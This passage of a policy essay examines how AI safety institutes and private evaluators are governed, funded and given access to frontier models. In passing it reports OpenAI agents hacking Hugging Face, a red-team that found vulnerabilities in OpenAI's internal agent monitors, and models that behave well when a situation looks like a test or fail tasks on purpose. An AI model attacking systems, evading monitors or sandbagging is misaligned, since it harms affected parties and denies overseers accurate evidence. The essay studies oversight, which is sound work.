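The prospects for a strong bill look poor. When the White House launched an executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Time is also short, because bills that do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January have to start again. PYMNTS (2026) described another House package, from Ted Lieu and Obernolte, as "something of a placeholder" until then.

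Britain's institute exists by ministerial decision, so Andy Burnham could move it to the Cabinet Office without an act of Parliament. The AI minister's October promise to "legislate wherever necessary" leaves open whether the institute would gain a right of access or protection from ministers.

### More power, more lobbying

Legal powers give companies more to lose, so they have more reason to lobby. Telecoms companies spent over $50 million on lobbying while Congress wrote the Telecommunications Act of 1996, von Knebel notes, and the resulting law relaxed limits on media ownership. Strong powers also don't protect a regulator from later pressure. Internet providers spent hundreds of millions of dollars lobbying the Federal Communications Commission over net neutrality, the rule that they must treat all traffic equally. In 2017 the commission repealed its protections under a chairman who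 had once been a lawyer for Verizon. The new president had chosen the chairman, so political control probably contributed as much to the repeal as lobbying did.

Supporters can reply that companies already lobby about AI, and that a statute can at least make those contacts public. They can also draw on a distinction that von Knebel takes from Carpenter and Moss's 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse than it should be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with none. To defeat the case for legal powers, critics would have to show that strong capture is likely.

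A federal law that overrides state laws raises the risk that the public will lose its state protections and get a compliant federal regulator in return. The senators' draft and the draft from Obernolte and Trahan would both override state laws, but the second would override only those on model development. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories asked the Senate to let states add stricter rules. This would limit the damage from federal capture, although developers would have to follow several sets of rules.

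### Slow laws and scarce skills

AI changes faster than most legislation. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its main powers over general-purpose models took effect two years later. Technical definitions can also become outdated. The Obernolte–Trahan draft covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As training methods improve, a model could become dangerous while staying below that threshold.

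Legislators can reduce this problem by fixing the powers in law and leaving the technical details to rules that officials can update. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the office demand documents and access without tying the office to a particular test. H.R. 9363 would give the institute and other agencies 180 days to define which systems the bill covers and would have them revise the definition as needed. This keeps the law current but gives officials discretion, and companies would lobby them over which systems to cover.

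The objection about skill is harder to answer, because a right to inspect source code is of little use to an office where nobody can interpret it. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for the office's work on general-purpose models by 2030. Von Knebel cites the UK institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, as an example of how governments can build expertise, but it lacks most of the legal safeguards needed to keep that expertise independent.

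A legal power can lead to capture if the staff using it are weak. A developer could answer a demand for documents with thousands of pages, and overworked officials might have to rely on the developer's summary. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to help, but Christoph notes that few independent people are qualified to assess frontier models. The American bills would make it easier to offer competitive pay, but H.R. 9363 would limit these specially paid experts to 15, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. Europe's experience so far supports the critics' claim that powers do not create expertise. But experts still need powers, because a company that objects to their report of a serious flaw might withhold its next model.

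### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

George Stigler's warning that established firms use regulation to keep out competitors applies to safety rules too. A developer has to pay for lawyers, documentation and audits however many customers it has, so these costs are a greater burden on a small company. Large developers also have the staff to help officials write the standards, and can steer those standards towards their own existing practices.

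Von Knebel gives the example of credit rating agencies. Moody's, S&P and Fitch lobbied the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make it hard for rivals to gain official recognition as rating organisations. The rule was supposed to guarantee quality, but it protected the incumbents, and the resulting oligopoly contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

The EU's fines show how a rule can burden smaller companies more. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so companies with a turnover below €500 million risk more than 3%. A company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it, ten times the share that Alphabet risks. The Commission can impose less than the maximum, but the difference would still matter to a small developer's investors.

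Lawmakers can exempt smaller firms from the most expensive duties. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety plan, while the duty to report on new models and incidents would start at $50 million. Duties like these put most of the burden on incumbents. The rating agencies' barrier, by contrast, controlled who could enter the market. Requiring government approval before any advanced model could launch would be closer to that barrier, especially if the approved tests were based on the largest companies' own methods.

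Voluntary arrangements can also favour incumbents. Under the June executive order, the government helps select "trusted partners" that receive early access to frontier models, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. An institute that relies on companies' goodwill will also tend to know OpenAI and Anthropic far better than it knows a company that started last year. A newcomer can read a legal threshold and challenge it in court, but has no comparable way to contest an institute's informal ties with larger rivals.

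## The case for direct control by elected governments

Supporters of direct control think elected leaders should have power over an AI safety institute because voters can remove a government but not an institute's director. Campaigners for legal safeguards want to limit what a minister can do to an institute. The Trump administration moved toward direct control during 2026, and the Supreme Court made it harder for Congress to resist.

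### Who should weigh safety against growth

A test can show that a model helps an amateur break into a hospital's network, but it can't show whether the public should accept that risk in return for the model's benefits. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, can find flaws in a bank's software that an attacker could exploit or the bank could repair. How long to delay such a model depends on how much people value security, economic growth and a lead over China. Specialists in machine learning have no better claim than anyone else to decide how much each of these matters.

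Elected leaders already make decisions about AI oversight. A draft of President Trump's June order on AI gave the government 90 days to review a new model. Trump rejected the draft because he was concerned it would stifle innovation, and the final version allowed up to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Americans who think 30 days is too short know that Trump is responsible, whereas responsibility would be less clear if a panel of scientists had set the limit.

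The same reasoning applies to an institute's priorities. Testers who spend a month on bias have a month less to spend on the risk of biological weapons. On this view, Peter Kyle made an ordinary political choice when he took bias out of the UK institute's remit, and a later government can reverse it.

But politicians also listen to companies. The Brennan Center cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House AI post in March, was instrumental in getting Trump to hold back the order, and dropped his opposition once the review period was cut to 30 days. Some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions. Under direct control, companies might not need to capture the institute if they can persuade the politician who controls it.

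### Findings that may need to stay secret

The national-security argument rests on the abilities of the newest models, which can find unknown flaws in software, write working code to exploit them and carry out complex attacks with little human help, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). A hostile state could learn from a detailed public report which model to steal and what to use it for. Biological findings may need to stay secret for longer than findings about software, because the human body can't be patched as software can.

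The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies this reasoning to hacking. It makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency responsible for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. These agencies need only consult the Commerce Department, which houses the US institute.

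About a week after Trump signed the order, news outlets reported that his officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal story, linked the instruction to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

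Those fears don't justify halting everything the institute publishes. Some of its reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who supports the NSA's involvement, told the White House that such reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms, and asked it to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the institute no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate content. An attacker gains very little from learning that a chatbot repeats Chinese government propaganda.

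Secrecy can also serve the companies. Under the order, developers provide models on terms that protect their intellectual property as well as national security. An outsider who learns that a result is secret can't tell whether publishing it would endanger the country or merely embarrass the developer. Independence from the White House would not solve this problem by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency either.

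### Closer to the people who can act

In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute.

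*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, described critics' fears that the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the industry. It also reported the opposite view, that working closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The institute could use both, since it had no permanent director and its budget was about an eighth of the UK institute's.

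Britain's experience gives some support to the optimistic view. Since the UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July, the government has promised it more money, and the Prime Minister has published its warning. But there were also alarming incidents in 2026, including the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the institute might have received the same money and attention because of them even if it had not moved.

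An institute's closeness to elected leaders matters most when a finding calls for quick action by several agencies. The institute cannot make a hospital update its software, but a president can order several departments to work on the problem. In June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole in the models' safeguards, before the new classified testing could have begun. Supporters of direct control could reasonably argue that the government would rely less on such tips if its own testers were closer to the decision.

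Attention from the centre of government can be unsteady, though. In May, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that officials had to walk back a colleague's suggestion of safety reviews like those of the FDA, the agency that approves medicines. By September the disagreements had become a split over strategy, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026), although Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team". A month later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. An institute that owes its influence to one or two officials may lose it when they leave or fall out of favour.

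### The president's power to remove officials

American supporters of direct control can also appeal to the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court concluded that a president must be able to dismiss the officials who carry out the laws on his behalf. The case arose after Woodrow Wilson fired a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without consulting the Senate.

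Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court made an exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, although the statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court ruled against him because it saw the commission's work as closer to that of a court or a legislature. Congress gave similar protection to the leaders of dozens of agencies.

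In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC does executive work when it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. His opinion overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

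Roberts also made a democratic argument that applies well beyond the FTC. James Madison had described a chain in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the public. If Congress breaks that chain, voters no longer know whom to punish for a bad decision. Roberts added that officials shielded from the president often become more subservient to Congress. The expiry dates in the pending bills on the US institute illustrate this point.

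Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued in dissent that no provision of the Constitution deals specifically with removal, and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be treated differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court upheld removal protection for the Fed's governors the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

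The ruling does not settle what protection Congress could give a testing body inside a department. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties". He contrasted this with "investigative and informative" powers, which may simply help Congress legislate. Testing models by agreement and reporting the results looks more like investigation than enforcement. But the US institute belongs to the Commerce Department and represents American interests abroad, so it would be hard to argue that it simply assists Congress.

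Campaigners who want the institute to have both power over companies and protection from politicians therefore face a dilemma. If Congress let it demand access to models and punish refusals, it would be enforcing a law against private parties, and the case for shielding its leaders from the president would be much weaker. Without those powers, it has a better claim to protection, but companies can refuse it access.

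The director's rank could also affect whether Congress can restrict their removal. Under H.R. 9363 the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who might count as an "inferior officer", meaning one who works under a more senior official. The Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain inferior officers, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the new ruling may have called this into question. Ordinary staff may also be less secure. The law professor Gillian Metzger noted in the ABA Journal that the opinion made no exception for civil service protections, though other precedents still support them.

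Congress could also require the Senate to confirm the director, or put the institute under a board that cannot act without a quorum. It could set procedures, such as requiring the institute to keep all raw results and publish a summary by a fixed date. These procedural rules would probably survive a legal challenge, because the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

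Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. It could set up a testing body modelled on the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. That body would be better protected from the White House, but it would have less access to classified intelligence and to the officials who can act on a warning.

### What a finding says and what to do about it

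The arguments for political control support letting elected leaders decide how to respond to a test result, but not letting them dictate the result. Suppose testers find that a model breaks into a simulated water company's network in four attempts out of ten. A president can decide that the model's benefits justify its release, and voters can judge him for it. He has no mandate to make the testers report two successes instead of four, because an election doesn't determine how often an attack works. Roberts's argument about blame also depends on accurate findings, since voters can judge a president's decision fairly only if they can learn what he knew when he made it.

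Presidents also need honest results to make their own decisions. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), Chris Fall, then the US institute's director, said in May that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding AI's implications for national security. If a White House pressed its testers for reassuring answers, it would be making decisions about cyberattacks and bioweapons based on bad information.

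It can be hard to separate the facts from the policy. Under the June order, how much hacking ability makes a model a special concern is a policy choice, and it makes sense for an official who answers to the president to make it. Whether a particular model has that much ability is a factual question. Because the NSA's director decides both, an administration that wanted to spare a model that label could influence the measurement instead of openly raising the threshold.

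A government can also mislead the public by leaving out a subject, even if it changes no numbers. Khanna's complaint about Chinese propaganda describes such a gap, but *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, connects it with the institute's lack of a permanent leader. The cause may have been neglect rather than pressure. The Associated Press likewise reported a fear that officials would alter findings, but no case of them doing so.

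### Can outsiders check secret findings?

A finding can be kept secret from the public and still be shared beyond the White House. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to AI models, "with a classified annex if necessary". An institute could write its reports the same way. The public part would give the model, the type of risk and the overall conclusion, and the annex would contain the details that could help an attacker.

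Legislators could then compare the two parts. Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, and their aides can get security clearances. The law already requires intelligence agencies to keep the House Intelligence Committee "fully and currently informed", as Himes, Carson and Castro (2026) reminded officials in a July letter about election intelligence. That requirement applies to the NSA, so it should cover the agency's secret AI tests. The US institute is not an intelligence agency, so Congress would probably need to pass a similar requirement for it.

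Such duties are useful only if officials obey them. In another letter about elections that month, the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that the intelligence agencies were violating several laws meant to keep Congress informed of foreign adversaries' plans. As the minority party, they had little power to compel an answer. A legislator who learns in a secret briefing that officials have buried a finding also cannot freely tell the public.

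Legislators also need somebody to explain the evidence. When the House Homeland Security Committee wanted to understand Mythos, the model's developer, Anthropic, gave a closed-door briefing with a live demonstration, according to CyberScoop. Members saw the model's abilities for themselves but had to rely on Anthropic's account of them. A right to question the government's own testers in private, without White House officials present, would give legislators a second source.

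Another government can also be a check, because neither government can easily suppress a result that both hold. Khanna was able to quote a July evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which the US and UK institutes had carried out together after the reported halt to American publications. It found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Washington had little reason to protect a Chinese company's model. Joint tests of an unreleased American model would need the developer's agreement and probably the White House's.

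## The case for moving evaluation outside government

Some critics think that companies or politicians will capture any state institute, and that someone outside government should therefore test the models. In June 2026, for example, Trump's officials reportedly told the US institute to pause its public reports, but METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, kept publishing. According to METR's *Updates*, it released summaries of its pre-launch tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

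An evaluator outside government still needs money, access to models and a reason to do its job well. Three designs meet these needs differently: a self-regulator that the industry funds, private auditors that a state licenses, and research groups that companies invite in.

### A self-regulator for AI companies

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, licenses their staff and monitors the markets for manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA can expel a firm, which then loses the right to sell securities to the public.

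Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and class any model that scored above its thresholds as a frontier model. The developer would share the model up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and whether it tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards. They would develop the first tests in consultation with the companies, then learn to write secret ones that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the method was shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

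Hassabis proposes that the industry provide most of the money, because he expects top researchers and large-scale testing to be expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He does not say who would choose them, or what would happen to the body if it passed a dangerous model. The SEC must approve FINRA's new rules and can overturn its penalties, so an AI version would need a federal overseer with similar powers. That would again expose the body to political pressure, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss the overseer's leaders. There would still be one more layer between him and the testers than there is at the US institute.

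Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported growing support for the idea within a week. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026).

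Hassabis's plan would eventually bind his own company, which counts in its favour. But it would let a body funded by the largest developers control entry to the American market, and George Stigler's warning about established firms applies directly here. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, so a start-up would come under the body's control only when it began to compete with the companies funding that body.

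### Licensed auditors in California

California has gone furthest in writing private evaluation into law. Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 813, said California had to take the lead because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

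The law creates a status called "independent verification organization" for private auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. A state body, the Government Operations Agency, will decide who qualifies and has until January 2028 to write the criteria. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer may choose its auditor and pay it "reasonable market rates", but the fee must not depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant is free from the control of the companies it assesses. It must also set up a procedure for suspending or removing auditors for reasons including false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

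SB 813 addresses the problem of a bad evaluator more clearly than Hassabis does, but it does much less to give evaluators access to models. No developer has to hire an auditor, and an auditor has no legal right to see anything a developer withholds. Each auditor must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but does not have to report what it found in any model.

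Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to take part. In March 2025 it offered certified developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by their AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May it offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a lawsuit.

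Immunity would have made a lenient auditor extremely valuable, so dropping it removed a strong temptation, but also much of the reason to hire an auditor at all. Customers or insurers may still ask for audits, but unless they do, a developer with something to hide can avoid the system.

### Research groups that companies let in

Non-profit evaluators already do much of the work that is still only proposed under the other two designs. METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to those companies' models. In the six months to August 2026 it secured commitments of about $71 million, roughly seven times what Congress provided for the US institute that year, although the commitments may cover several years.

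METR gets some of its money from governments. The UK institute is one of its funders, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical advice on loss-of-control risks. But METR has enough donors that no single government could easily cripple it by withdrawing funding.

No public authority appoints or licenses METR, so none can disqualify it. If its work were poor, donors could stop funding it and companies could stop working with it, but a company could also stop working with it because its work was good.

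So far, companies have given METR more access over time. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence the public report disclosed but had no editorial control over it. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but the statement makes it harder for METR to stay silent about an important redaction.

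After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had been too limited, according to a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong.

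A review of OpenAI's internal monitoring went deeper. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that OpenAI used to watch AI agents working inside the company. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) say that OpenAI let them see its internal code, the monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's research and security staff. A public account followed on 22 October, about ten weeks after the exercise ended, and disclosed that they had found new vulnerabilities. The public account covered the system as it stood on 21 July and left out changes that OpenAI was already making.

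Less than a month later, OpenAI announced further work with METR. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the two have provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors, according to the announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So an outside evaluator published weaknesses at a named company and kept its access, which is encouraging and better than anything in the UK institute's public record. However, there is no sign that OpenAI objected to the publication, and an evaluator's access is most at risk after a dispute.

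### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

METR's new work is part of a wider OpenAI pilot. In September Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or work against their developers, had argued for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It reasoned that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose early in development, so tests on a finished model could not have caught it. Six Apollo staff will now spend four months at OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026).

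Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused.

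Transluce, a non-profit research lab, accepted a shorter and more restrictive arrangement with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and to some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. OpenAI provides computing power and desks but no payment. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get access to anything beyond the original agreement. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

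Transluce itself says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

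The new terms are still better than the old ones. A year earlier, OpenAI required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing, and its sample contract treated all output from unreleased models as confidential, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Apollo's agreement rules out redacting a result just because it is embarrassing, a protection missing from the published extracts of the 2025 contracts. But OpenAI offered these terms voluntarily and can offer worse ones next time.

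### When the audited choose and pay the auditor

Credit ratings show how private evaluation can go wrong. In the early 1970s the big American rating agencies began charging the companies that issued bonds instead of the investors who relied on the ratings. A bank that wanted a top rating for a bundle of mortgages could then go to another agency if the first was too strict. In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

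It is hard to say how much of this failure came from the fees. The agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and an honest analyst could have made that mistake. A randomised trial can separate the effect of a conflict of interest from an honest mistake much better.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years. The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors.

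The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

To check the auditors' readings, the researchers had engineers repeat measurements at plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as ordinary error. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them. Plants in the new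 system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest improvement.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also concerned a quantity that engineers could measure again soon afterwards. An AI evaluation involves more judgement, for example about how hard testers should try to draw out a dangerous ability. This makes repeat checks more difficult, but it also makes a lenient auditor harder to detect.

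The Gujarat case counts against the model California has chosen. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but auditors still know that they may lose next year's contract if their report is strict. OpenAI likewise says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the findings, but the same concern about repeat business applies. An agency that can remove bad auditors helps only if it learns that their reports are wrong, and the law does not require anyone to repeat an auditor's tests.

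Hassabis's body would do better in one respect, because developers would pay into a common fund and could not choose a different examiner. But if the fund had only a few large contributors, each could have leverage over the body, a problem shared by public regulators that depend on user fees.

METR and Transluce refuse OpenAI's money to avoid the conflict of interest that fees would create. They still depend on the company for access, and a research group that has built its reputation on inside access to AI companies would lose a great deal if those companies shut it out.

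### Would several evaluators be harder to capture than one?

Supporters of outside evaluation reply that a single institute is easier to influence than several evaluators. A minister who installs a compliant director can affect every official finding. With five evaluators, a company or government would have to influence all of them, because one mild report would stand out beside four harsh ones. Evaluators also have different weaknesses, since the US institute depends on Congress for its budget and METR depends on donors.

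The reply works only if several evaluators examine the same thing. The four groups in OpenAI's pilot mostly have different tasks. Apollo looks for models that subvert control, METR examines one large training run, and Transluce assesses the quality of OpenAI's own tests. If one of them missed something, the others might never find out. Having many auditors did not keep them honest in Gujarat, and when a developer can choose its auditor, a larger pool makes it easier to find a lenient one.

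The evaluators are also less separate than one might assume from their number. METR and Redwood worked together on both of the summer's exercises at OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks its role in the pilot looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

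METR's exercise with four companies also suggests an advantage in assessing rivals together. A company that stays out has to explain why, and readers can compare those that join. An outside evaluator could use this pressure just as well as a government institute could.

### What still needs a government

Even a strong network of private evaluators would have to leave some work to the state, because some national-security tests need classified knowledge. The standards body Hassabis proposes would work on such tests with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. Private evaluators can employ people with security clearances, but the government grants those clearances and can withdraw them, so an evaluator that needs them is again exposed to political pressure.

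Only a public authority can force a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. Hassabis's plan depends on that power once testing becomes compulsory. A non-profit that finds a serious flaw can only warn the company and, if its contract allows, the public.

A state institute could also repeat a random sample of private evaluators' tests, the check that made a difference in Gujarat. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have the US institute review private auditors' reports, which is a much weaker check than running the tests again. To repeat them, the institute would need access to the model and enough experts of its own.

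## Does access by consent limit what evaluators can find and publish?

The conclusions testers can reach about a model depend on how much of it the developer lets them see. The developer also has some influence over what they write, because they need its consent for the next test. A government can also try to limit access, as the White House did in September 2026 when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers.

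### What each level of access allows

At the shallowest level of access, testers use the model through the same public interface as a paying customer. One dangerous answer is enough to show that the model gives dangerous help, but testers can't show that it lacks a dangerous ability, because a refusal may hide knowledge that a cleverer question would bring out.

The next level of access is to a version without safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model, which answers almost anything. Testers can use it to distinguish what a model can't do from what it refuses to do. If the helpful-only version can't explain how to make a nerve agent, an attacker gains little by getting past the public version's safeguards. If it can, public safety depends on those safeguards, and testers know how strong they need to be.

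Access to a model's written reasoning helps testers work out why it behaved as it did. Developers often show customers only a summary. The full text may reveal that a model behaved well because the situation looked like a test, or that it failed a task on purpose. But the text doesn't include everything that affects the model's answer, so innocent-looking reasoning is only moderate evidence of innocent behaviour.

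Testers with access to a model's weights can measure activity inside the network and look for patterns that tend to accompany deception. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability emerges, which is one of the better ways to check that an ability is absent. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who steals them has the model, but they can reduce that risk by letting testers run experiments on the company's computers.

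Training information covers the data the model learned from, the behaviour that training rewarded, and earlier versions of the model. If a developer trained a model on questions very similar to those in an institute's honesty test, a good score is weak evidence of how honest the model is elsewhere, and only someone who knows about the training can discover this.

Some evaluators can now examine the company as well as its model. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). Such access can help evaluators check whether a company runs the safeguards it describes.

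Shallow access limits reassuring conclusions much more than alarming ones. If testers use only a model's public interface and get no dangerous help from it, a careful report would say only that they failed to get such help in the time they had. A minister could easily read this as a finding that the model is safe, so a report can mislead even if nobody has softened it.

### What the institutes have had

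Companies were slow to deliver the access they had promised in 2023. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have let the UK institute test a model before release. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Two months later Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it.

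The UK and US institutes then jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In their reports, published in November and December 2024, they called the findings preliminary and said that more time and resources could have widened them. Neither report made clear how much more time the testers would have wanted.

Evaluators may have had less time for testing since then. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving its staff and outside groups days for some safety tests, rather than the months they previously had. The June 2026 executive order allows the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, but developers take part voluntarily.

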